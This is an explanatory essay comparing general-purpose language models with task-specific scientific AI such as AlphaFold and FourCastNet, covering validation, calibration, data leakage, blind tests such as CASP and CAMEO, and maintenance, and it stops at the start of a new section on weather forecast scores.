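# General-purpose and task-specific AI in science and forecasting: reliability, accountability and evaluation

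## The two kinds of system and the four questions asked of them

Researchers and forecasters use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence. A task-specific system, also called a specialised system, turns one defined kind of input into one defined kind of output. For example, it might predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, or the weather six hours ahead from the present state of the atmosphere. A general-purpose model takes a very wide range of requests from outside users, who reach it through a chat window or a programming interface. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network that learns first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known examples. The two kinds are increasingly alternatives for the same jobs, and the choice between them affects how people discover errors and who has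 to correct them.

### How each kind is built

Both kinds of system are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. Training feeds the network examples, measures its error on each one and adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the error. The two kinds differ mostly in the examples they are trained on and in what counts as an error.

AlphaFold 2, a protein model from DeepMind, is an elaborate case of the task-specific recipe. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes in a protein's chain of amino acids, a set of aligned related sequences, and the known structures of a few similar proteins where these exist. From these it predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. During training, a program lines up the predicted structure with the true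 one at one point, matching both position and orientation, then measures how far each predicted atom is from its true place and caps the largest distances. It repeats this from many other points. A network with a low average distance has more or less done what its users want.

FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, has an even more plainly defined task. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (*FourCastNet*, 2022) trained it to take 20 weather variables on a global grid of 721 by 1,440 points, about 20.8 million numbers, and predict the same variables six hours later. It does not accept written questions. For longer forecasts, each output becomes the next input, so a four-day forecast takes sixteen steps. The training data came from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather consistently from observations and a physics-based weather model. Physics-based models forecast by solving the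 equations of the atmosphere.

A large language model goes through more stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, describes. In pre-training, the network processes a very large collection of text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece of text that came next. If the next word is "Paris", the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Post-training then adjusts the network using worked examples, human ratings of its answers, and rewards for solutions that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Finally, developers build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface,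 web access and content processing.

Nothing in pre-training is specific to proteins or storms. A language model can answer a question about a protein because people have written about proteins, and pre-training rewards accurate predictions of what they wrote, whether or not they were right. Post-training can narrow this gap between what is rewarded and what is correct, most obviously where a program can check the answer, while for AlphaFold the gap was small from the start.

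The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls scientific tools like AlphaFold "natural law models". It defines these as AI models that learn from experimental data or physics-based simulations and are designed around the underlying natural phenomenon. Its other examples include the weather model GenCast, the DNA model Evo2 and two models that propose new materials. IFP lists them alongside assistants built on language models, which help researchers write code, digest papers and analyse data, and agents, which are language models that take several steps by themselves and can call other software. IFP considers natural law models and these language-model systems complementary, with scientists and agents both using natural law models to develop and refine hypotheses.

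The name suggests a lot, but IFP itself cautions that such a model need not contain a finished theory, and notes that weather models like GenCast have not discovered new weather phenomena. The category is also narrower than that of task-specific systems. A hospital alert that learns from patient records is task-specific because it does one defined job, but it falls outside this category because it learns partly how doctors order tests and keep records, rather than a law of nature.

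### Generality as a matter of degree

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025), which argues for building narrow systems, offers a working definition: a system is general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. The paper uses this definition because the number of purposes a system has depends on how they are labelled. For example, a language model that translates messages on a social media platform looks more or less general depending on whether its purpose is called "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next piece of text". Internal complexity does not make a system general either, so a recommendation engine with trillions of parameters is still specialised if recommending is the only service it offers.

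They concede that the definition is not fully rigorous. They suggest counting the functions in a system's programming interface, but a chat model may have only one function, which takes in text and returns text, so a literal count would make it as specialised as a calculator. The count has to cover the tasks people can use that function for, and for a chat model that list has no obvious end.

The two kinds of system cannot be told apart by their architecture. *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* explains that the central block of AlphaFold 2 derives from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, whose attention mechanism identifies which parts of an input are relevant to one another. Jumper and colleagues also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the aligned sequences, an exercise borrowed from language modelling. FourCastNet has a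 transformer backbone too.

Systems can also become more general or more specialized. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* reports that AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, alone or in complex with proteins. Developers can also tune a general-purpose language model to a single field such as chemistry.

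Official bodies define general-purpose AI differently. The Safety Report counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt models of its type to various tasks, such as finding where a small molecule binds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, use a different test. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with ten times as many operations, which doesn't qualify because it generates none of these and does only a narrow set of tasks. AlphaFold 3 doesn't generate language either, so it doesn't meet the rule of thumb, though the Commission allows exceptions. By El-Mhamdi and colleagues'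 count, AlphaFold 3 is much closer to FourCastNet than to ChatGPT. Its users can submit more kinds of molecule than before, but the output is still a structure.

### The four questions

Four questions apply to any of these systems. How do people validate the system, that is, measure its errors on unseen cases under conditions like those of its intended use? Can anyone trace a wrong result to the component, input or person that caused it (error attribution)? What do experts in the field do with the output before somebody acts on it? Who keeps the system up to date?

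A broad system should be harder to validate, because no test can cover everything that users may ask. A meteorologist can score every FourCastNet forecast against the weather that followed. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose models, in which test results before release do not reliably predict performance in real use. But much of the difficulty goes away once a user settles on one task. Someone who wants a language model only to sort abstracts by topic can test it on 500 abstracts, just as they would test a specialised classifier.

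Errors should be easier to trace in a system with fewer moving parts. When FourCastNet misses a storm, the fault may lie in the starting data, the training data or the network. With a chat product, it may also lie in the wording of the request, a web page the system retrieved or a content filter. The Safety Report notes that identical inputs can produce inconsistent outputs, which makes a mistake hard to reproduce. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the general point that engineers can test each module on its own when each has one defined job. The network itself is not transparent in either kind of system. A language model, unlike AlphaFold, may write out intermediate steps that a person can read, but those steps may not be what produced the answer.

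A general model's breadth both helps and hinders expert oversight. Specialists can question the model in plain language, but so can people who cannot judge its answers. The Safety Report cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Predicted protein structures, unlike a general model's answers, mostly reach people who work with such structures.

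Users of a broad system have less maintenance to do but less control over it. The provider of a hosted model updates it for everyone at once, often by fine-tuning it further and linking it to databases of recent facts. Customers may then be running a different model from the one they validated. An update that the provider does not announce is called a silent update. The owner of a task-specific system decides when to retrain it, and can often afford to. Pathak and colleagues trained FourCastNet in about 16 hours on 64 graphics processors, and IFP estimates that training GenCast cost about $10,000. The Safety Report puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But someone has to remain responsible for retraining a task-specific system. Pathak and colleagues expected to train FourCastNet only once, with light fine-tuning afterwards.

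### Calibration, leakage and distribution shift

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system states 90% confidence in each of 200 answers and 150 are correct, it is right 75% of the time and overconfident by 15 percentage points. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here each correct answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.21. If the system had stated 75% confidence in each answer, the average would have been 0.1875.

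AlphaFold 2's confidence score comes from a small extra network that predicts, for each amino acid, how closely the structure will match experiment on a scale of 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues checked these scores on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17, so a confidence of 90 corresponded to an average accuracy of about 88.6. There was a fair amount of scatter around the line (a correlation of 0.76).

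Users of a language model can ask how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is only more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models of July 2026, suggest that this is sometimes a serious problem and sometimes not a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving 50% on every problem. Some of this gap probably comes from the selection, since choosing the problems with the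 highest estimates favours estimates that are too high. On question answering, the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found about 98% confidence against 82% accuracy. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the gap between confidence and accuracy was a tenth of a point.

Calibration also differs between models on the same task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, when asked to name the author of a text, Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The confidence a model states in text can therefore match its measured accuracy, contrary to the stronger reading of the objection. But a good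 match on portraits is no reason to expect one on conjectures, so users have to check calibration on their own task.

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model, during training or at the time of prediction. If 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data, a model that recalls all 200 and gets 70% of the others right scores 76%, although its accuracy on new questions is 70%. The problem is old and not confined to language models. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that documented errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. The errors affected 329 papers, and there was leakage in every field.

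Overlap between training and test data can be subtle. Pathak and colleagues split their weather records by year, training on 1979 to 2015, tuning on 2016 and 2017, and holding out 2018 onward for the test. If they had split the records at random, the test could have included a morning for which the network had already trained on the midnight before and the noon after. Outsiders often cannot check for overlap when a language model has been trained on much of the web, because developers disclose little about their training data. The best protection is a blind test, in which entrants submit their predictions before the answers are public.

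Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A tool that is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones would score 91.5% on a test where nine in ten cases are common. In a laboratory where half the cases are rare, the same tool would score 77.5%.

Specialised systems can also fail this way. *Improving prediction accuracy in chimeric proteins with windowed multiple sequence alignment* took short protein fragments that AlphaFold predicts accurately on their own and joined them to common carrier proteins, as laboratories do when they engineer new molecules. Both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predicted the fragments less accurately once they were joined. Both models draw on evolutionary patterns across families of related sequences, and the joined proteins did not evolve. Stated confidence is only a partial safeguard, at least for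 language models, because their self-assessments also get worse under distribution shift, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* points out.

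## AlphaFold: protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biochemists call residues once linked. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 experimenters had done it for about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known amino acid sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence within minutes or hours. Scientists have measured its errors more thoroughly than those of almost any other AI system.

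### From sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 first uses standard programs to search databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein. The programs arrange the matches in a table with one row per relative and one column per position in the chain. This table, called a multiple sequence alignment, contains indirect evidence of the protein's shape. For example, a positively charged residue at position 20 might touch a negatively charged one at position 95. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 breaks the contact, and a second mutation at position 95 can restore it. The two positions therefore tend to change together as the protein evolves. Positions that do so across many relatives are probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

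The network keeps two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues. A stack of 48 blocks, which Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer, updates both. Each block passes correlations from the alignment into the pair table, then uses the pair table to decide which parts of the alignment deserve attention. It also nudges the pair table towards geometric consistency by updating each pair from the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

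A second part of the network, the structure module, turns these tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves them over several rounds. It is allowed to break the chain as it does so, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest. This freedom also means that AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts knots that the real protein does not have. The network then takes its own output as input and repeats the whole process. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects impossible bond lengths and angles, although this step does not make the structure more accurate overall.

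Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks to see what it would predict at every stage. For the protein LmrP, the network found the final structure within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth.

The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, and all dated from before May 2018. The team used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, then trained a new network on a mixture of experimental structures and the more confident predictions. The new network predicts the structure most likely to appear in the archive. It receives no information about temperature, acidity or bound molecules, but it can still predict roughly the right shape for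 a protein that folds only around a haem group (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin), because the sequence alone often shows that a haem belongs there.

AlphaFold's predictions depend on the alignment, so a user can sometimes trace a bad prediction to a poor input. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and gains little above about 100. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence collections and repeated their tests, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but fell by more than 20 points for a few. After a poor prediction, the user can count the sequences in the alignment and look for more if there are few, but the cause is harder to find if there are already plenty.

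Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It replaces both main parts of AlphaFold 2. According to *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly*, a simpler "Pairformer" replaces the Evoformer, works more directly on how parts of the molecule interact, and relies less on the alignment. A diffusion module, which uses the same general method as many image generators, replaces the structure module. The new module starts with a random cloud of atoms and moves them, step by step, into a structure. Because it places individual atoms rather than residues, the same procedure works for DNA, RNA and small molecules.

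### Blind tests: CASP and CAMEO

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. The organisers release the sequences, entrants submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures. Entrants do not see the experimental structures before they submit, so leakage is not a concern. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, assessors judge the entries blind and may not compete in the parts of the contest that they assess.

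AlphaFold 2 entered the CASP14 structure-prediction assessment in 2020. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å across 87 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units. The next best of the 146 entries had a median of 2.8 Å. Error here is the usual measure, the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms once the predicted and experimental backbones are superimposed, taken over the best-fitting 95% of residues. With side chains included, the figures were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. Jumper and colleagues later tested AlphaFold on 3,144 whole chains that were newer than its training data and had no close match in it, and found a median backbone error of 1.46 Å. Whole chains are a harder test because the domains must also be placed correctly relative to one another.

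The most recent round with full published results is CASP16, from 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that accuracy on single proteins has stopped rising, probably because predictions already match experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. The poorer results were mostly for large proteins. Of the 21 cases in which the best prediction scored below 90 out of 100, only three had fewer than 500 residues. AlphaFold 3 was modestly better than AlphaFold 2, and the best single entrant, which worked mainly on improving alignments, did slightly better than either.

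Predictions are less reliable for complexes of several proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult, probably because an antibody and its target share no evolutionary history that an alignment could detect. The group that did best on these combined AlphaFold with a traditional physics-based docking program, but still did poorly on three of eight. For RNA without a known related structure, almost every entry was poor. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is mainly because the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins to learn from.

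CASP (2026) aimed its seventeenth round at these weak areas, with a separate category for immune complexes. First results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the candidates. The news came from the Tianjin centre itself and gives only rankings. A team can come first in immune complexes while getting most of them wrong, so it is not yet clear how much the field has improved on them.

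The US National Institutes of Health did not renew CASP's grant in 2025, and Google DeepMind, AlphaFold's developer, provided interim funding. John Jumper of DeepMind also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. DeepMind has a product in the field, so its sponsorship is an obvious conflict of interest. The contest's design limits the damage because the targets come from dozens of unrelated laboratories, the assessors are independent, and CASP publishes all the predictions for anyone to rescore.

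A project called CAMEO tests prediction servers every week, filling the two-year gap between tests. Each week the Protein Data Bank announces the sequences of structures it is about to release. CAMEO sends these to the servers, collects their predictions before the structures appear, and scores them automatically. One of its baselines looks up each protein in the public database of AlphaFold predictions. In CAMEO's table of ten proteins for one week, this baseline had a structure for seven, with an average local accuracy of 87.0 out of 100. Its average over all ten was 60.9, because each missing protein counts as zero. Ten proteins are too few to rank methods closely, but a table like this would quickly reveal a broken server.

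General-purpose systems have also begun to predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents do this reasonably well with access to databases and much worse without it, and that they are barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 routinely makes this choice by running five trained networks and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence score.

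### Two kinds of confidence

AlphaFold gives each residue a score called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The actual test compares a prediction with an experimental structure. It takes the distances from a residue to all atoms within 15 Å, calculates the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If they are 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%, the residue scores 77.5. pLDDT is AlphaFold's estimate of this score, and users conventionally treat values above 90 as very high confidence and values below 70 as low.

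A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a forecast of how well a residue's immediate surroundings will match the true structure, not a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. It does not cover distant parts of the protein. For these, AlphaFold has a separate score, the predicted aligned error, which applies to pairs of residues. For residues *i* and *j*, it is the expected distance between the predicted and true positions of *j* when the two structures are aligned so that *i* matches exactly in position and orientation. The network assigns a probability to each of 64 ranges of error, and the score is the probability-weighted average. Each range is 0.5 Å wide except the last, which covers everything above 31.5 Å.

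Take an imaginary protein of 320 residues. Residues 1 to 150 form one domain with an average pLDDT of 93, and residues 171 to 320 form another with an average of 91. A loose linker of 20 residues joins them. Within each domain the predicted aligned error is about 2 Å. For residue 60 in the first domain and residue 240 in the second, suppose the network gives a 20% chance to an error of about 8 Å, 30% to about 18 Å and 50% to about 30 Å. The predicted aligned error is then

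0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.5 × 30 = 22 Å.

A biologist can safely examine the shape of either domain in this protein, but a groove between the two domains that looks like a good place for a drug to bind could be an accident of how the network placed them. The coordinate file has to give the domains a definite arrangement, even if that arrangement is uncertain. Nearly every residue has the colour for very high confidence, but the colours show pLDDT, which would hardly change if the second domain swung round by 90 degrees, because almost every residue would keep the same near neighbours.

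A high predicted aligned error can mean either that the protein is flexible at that point or that AlphaFold has too little evidence to place the domains, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Flexibility is common, however. The CASP16 assessors split some of the large proteins into separate units for scoring, and judged that all but two of the boundaries between units were probably flexible.

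### How often confident predictions are wrong

Most tests compare a prediction with the structure that experimenters deposited in the Protein Data Bank. But a deposited structure is itself an interpretation of data, so where the two disagree, the prediction might be right. X-ray crystallography produces a density map, which shows where the electrons in a crystal are and so where the atoms must be. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) checked how well both the predictions and the deposited structures fitted 102 high-quality maps, all calculated without using the deposited structures.

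The deposited structures fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions. Some of that difference came from gentle distortion across the whole molecule or from domains in slightly wrong positions. When Terwilliger and colleagues warped each prediction to remove these effects, the correlation rose only to 0.67, which means that many local details were also wrong.

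A protein can also take slightly different shapes in different crystals, which would be unfair to count as an error. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore used pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals as a baseline. The table compares the position of each residue's central carbon atom in the prediction and in the deposited structure.

| What is compared | Median difference | Share differing by more than 2 Å |
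|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About one in ten of the residues AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence was more than 2 Å out of place, roughly twice the rate between two crystal structures of the same protein. The typical error is small, but a few are very large, so an average can mislead. An error of 1 Å is harmless when comparing distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but it can ruin an attempt to work out how a drug molecule fits into a protein's binding pocket.

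Side chains, the parts of residues that do much of the chemistry, showed the same pattern. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited structure and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map, compared with 6% and 2% between pairs of crystals. Errors also occurred at important residues. Terwilliger and colleagues collected 733 residues that the original publications had singled out by name and found that 7% were incompatible with the map.

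These results don't show that pLDDT is badly calibrated. DeepMind's own figures had already implied errors of about this size, as Terwilliger and colleagues point out, and residues with lower scores were wrong more often. The problem arises when readers take "very high confidence" to mean "correct". If anything, the sample overstates AlphaFold's typical accuracy, because 86% of its residues scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

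Many of the low-scoring human residues belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts these as long loose ribbons, which an experienced user recognises at once. AlphaFold 3 can produce false helices there instead, because a diffusion model learns to turn noise into plausible structure whether or not the protein has any. Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, so that the new model would learn to produce ribbons too. The false structures usually still get very low confidence scores, but a user who ignores the scores may not notice the error because the structures look plausible.

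### Binding and function

One of AlphaFold 3's main selling points is predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein, which is useful in drug design. The CASP16 organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every group that entered this category. But the targets were relatively easy, because they were well-known drug targets and the Protein Data Bank already contained structures of some of them with other molecules bound. A model could do well on such a test either by learning the physics of binding or by memorising where molecules usually sit on proteins of that family.

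Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether models including AlphaFold 3 learn the physics of interactions between proteins and small molecules or rely on memorized patterns. They altered the chemistry of binding pockets so that the molecule should no longer bind as before, but the models often still put it in the same place. This suggests that the models rely heavily on memorized patterns. Such patterns are often correct for natural proteins, but the result is a reason to distrust the models on questions drug designers often ask, such as whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding.

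In *Confident and Wrong*, LoPrete and Jeremić (2026), of the company Aether Biomachines, examined the further step from structure to function. Protein designers often generate thousands of candidates by computer and keep those whose predicted structures have the highest confidence. LoPrete and Jeremić designed three panels of variants of lanmodulin, a protein that binds rare-earth metals. They selected one panel of 93 from about 10,000 generated candidates, using structural measures that included pLDDT. For another, they guided the design with a model trained on about 2,500 of the company's own binding measurements. They produced the third with a program that generates sequence and structure together around the metal. They then made the proteins and measured whether each bound the metal terbium.

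The panel of designs chosen for structural confidence had the highest structural confidence scores but the fewest proteins that bound terbium. Of the 90 designs in that panel that could be produced, 15 bound it (16.7%), compared with 80 of 96 (83.3%) in the panel guided by measurements and 47 of 76 (61.8%) in the third panel.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The panels differed in how the designs were generated as well as selected, so the gap between 16.7% and 83.3% is not due to the confidence filter alone. The scores came from Boltz-2, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, rather than from AlphaFold. The function model was trained mostly on lanmodulin variants and may do worse on other proteins. Aether also has a commercial interest in the result and keeps the data private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The comparison within each panel is more convincing because the design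 method is the same for every protein. The overall confidence score separated binders from non-binders fairly well in one panel but hardly better than chance in the other two.

It would be a mistake to add this result to AlphaFold's error rate. A predicted structure can be accurate and the protein still useless, because binding also depends on movement, water, acidity and fine chemical detail. CASP and CAMEO measure whether atoms are in the right places. They never tested whether a high pLDDT identifies proteins that work, and AlphaFold's developers did not train it to do so. The misplaced residues that Terwilliger and colleagues found, by contrast, are errors in the very thing AlphaFold exists to predict. (Programs that predict what an enzyme does are a different kind of tool, with failures of their own.)

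Responsibility for some errors is harder to assign. One of the proteins in the density-map study exists as a pair of chains that swap domains with each other, but AlphaFold wrongly predicted a single compact chain. Terwilliger and colleagues had deliberately run the single-chain version because it produced the 200 million predictions in the public database. A version for complexes might have done better. Before blaming the network, anyone tracing such an error has to check which version produced the structure and what the user left out of the input.

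### How structural biologists check a prediction

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses, and crystallographers have a routine for testing them. An X-ray beam passing through a crystal produces a pattern of spots. A detector can measure the spots' brightness but not the phase of each wave, and a density map requires both. Crystallographers can estimate the phases from a structure that closely resembles the unknown one, if they can place it correctly in the crystal. Before AlphaFold, they needed a similar protein whose structure was already known. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold predictions worked after every starting model based on a known structure had failed.

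*An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes how researchers use both confidence scores to trim the prediction and split it into single domains, so that unreliable loops and a wrong arrangement of domains do not spoil the fit. Standard software also converts pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position. The researchers then place the pieces, calculate a map and correct the model wherever it does not match. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents a tool that automates this cycle, alternating between prediction and rebuilding against the data.

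This risks circularity, because phases that come from a prediction can make the map resemble the prediction. Crystallographers guard against this by setting aside a small share of the spots and never fitting the model to them. The free R value measures how badly the finished model predicts these unused spots, so a model that only reproduces its starting point scores poorly. The unused spots serve the same purpose as a held-out test set in machine learning. Terwilliger and colleagues used the free R value to choose which maps were good enough for their study.

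Predictions can sometimes also help correct experimental structures. In CASP16, an assessor compared predictions with the data and was able to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found in a 2026 working paper that the overall pace of experimental structure determination had hardly changed since AlphaFold 2's release. By the end of their sample, researchers had used a predicted structure as a starting model for more than 60% of new experimental structures without a close known relative. Many other people who look at a predicted structure have no crystal and no plan to grow one, so the confidence scores are their only check.

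### Keeping the predictions current

Most users look up predicted structures in the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database rather than running AlphaFold themselves. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened the database in July 2021 with about 365,000 predictions and expanded it a year later to around 200 million. UniProt, the main public catalogue of protein sequences, displays these structures on its own pages.

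UniProt keeps changing as its curators add proteins, delete mistaken entries and correct sequences. If they find that a chain begins 12 residues later than they had thought, residue 100 in the corrected entry is residue 112 in the old prediction, and a researcher who matches the two by residue number will look in the wrong place. The AlphaFold database incorporates such corrections only in numbered versions. Each structure's file name includes the version number, so researchers can record exactly which prediction they used. Bertoni and colleagues (2026) describe an update that brought the database into line with UniProt's third release of 2025. Between updates, a separate project called AlphaSync checks for changed sequences and reruns AlphaFold 2 where necessary.

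The AlphaFold database still used AlphaFold 2 in 2026, two years after AlphaFold 3 appeared. Early that year it added predictions for pairs of proteins, having previously covered only single chains. One advantage of keeping AlphaFold 2 is that its weights are public and do not change, so the error rates that Terwilliger and colleagues measured in 2023 still apply, and anyone can rerun the model to check a result. Users of a hosted chat model can't assume that earlier measurements still apply, or that they can reproduce a result, after an unannounced update. AlphaFold 3's licence forbids commercial use, and several groups have built freely licensed alternatives, such as Boltz-2.

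Responsibility for future improvements is less clear. Google announced in 2026 that it had disbanded the AlphaFold team. Most of its members moved to Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, and some went to Isomorphic Labs, the sister company that helped develop AlphaFold 3. The database can keep serving its existing predictions without them, but outside groups would now probably have to fix any flaw in the network itself.

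## FourCastNet and the weather models that followed

Weather services have run physics-based forecasts on computers since the 1950s. FourCastNet, which NVIDIA and several American research institutions published in February 2022, was the first AI model detailed enough to compare directly with the best physics-based models. Its grid points are about 30 km apart at the equator, an eighth of the spacing in the leading AI model before it. AI models now produce official forecasts every day at the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Both still run physics-based models, which their AI models depend on.

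### From one map to the next

FourCastNet's 20 variables cover wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at the surface and a few heights, plus the total water vapour above each point. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), describes the atmosphere in much more detail, with more than 150 variables at over 50 heights.

The network first cuts the map into square patches. With patches of 8 by 8 grid points there are 16,200 of them. The weather over one patch depends on distant ones, so the network has to combine information from across the globe. An ordinary transformer would do this by comparing every patch with every other, about 262 million pairs in each layer. FourCastNet uses a Fourier transform instead, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves. Long waves represent patterns the size of continents, and short waves represent local detail. A small network adjusts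 the strength of each wave, and a simple rule then shrinks the results and removes the weakest:

S(x) = sign(x) × max(|x| − λ, 0)

If λ is 0.01, 0.25 becomes 0.24 and 0.005 becomes 0. The network then converts the waves back into a map and adds the original map to it. Changing a single long wave alters the whole map, so distant patches can affect one another without the network comparing them in pairs. For N patches, the amount of computation grows in proportion to N log N rather than N². With 16,200 patches, N log N is roughly 230,000 and N² is roughly 262 million.

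Rain needs different treatment because most places have none at any moment and a few have a great deal. Pathak and colleagues trained a second network to estimate rainfall from the first network's output. They trained it on the logarithm of rainfall, which makes it less likely to predict zero everywhere, and gave it a final layer that cannot produce negative values.

### How small errors grow

FourCastNet uses its output as its next input, so every error carries forward. Suppose each six-hour step enlarges the existing temperature error by 5% and adds a new error of 0.05°C. After *n* steps the error is 1.05ⁿ − 1 degrees, or 0.2°C after one day, 1.2°C after four days and 2.9°C after a week. If the steps added new errors without enlarging the old ones, the total after a week would be 1.4°C.

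Some of this growth in error occurs because the atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical states drift apart. Physics-based forecasts deteriorate for the same reason. AI models have a further problem. FourCastNet was trained on realistic maps, but from the second step onward its input is its own slightly unrealistic output. This small distribution shift can get worse with every step. Pathak and colleagues therefore added a second phase of training, in which the network predicted two steps in a row and was penalized for errors in both.

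ECMWF (2026) has since taken this further by training its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on forecasts of up to 72 hours, or twelve steps. Another remedy is to take fewer steps. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental version of AIFS that forecasts up to six weeks ahead in 24-hour steps, so it needs 42 steps instead of 168.

### Average scores and blurred forecasts

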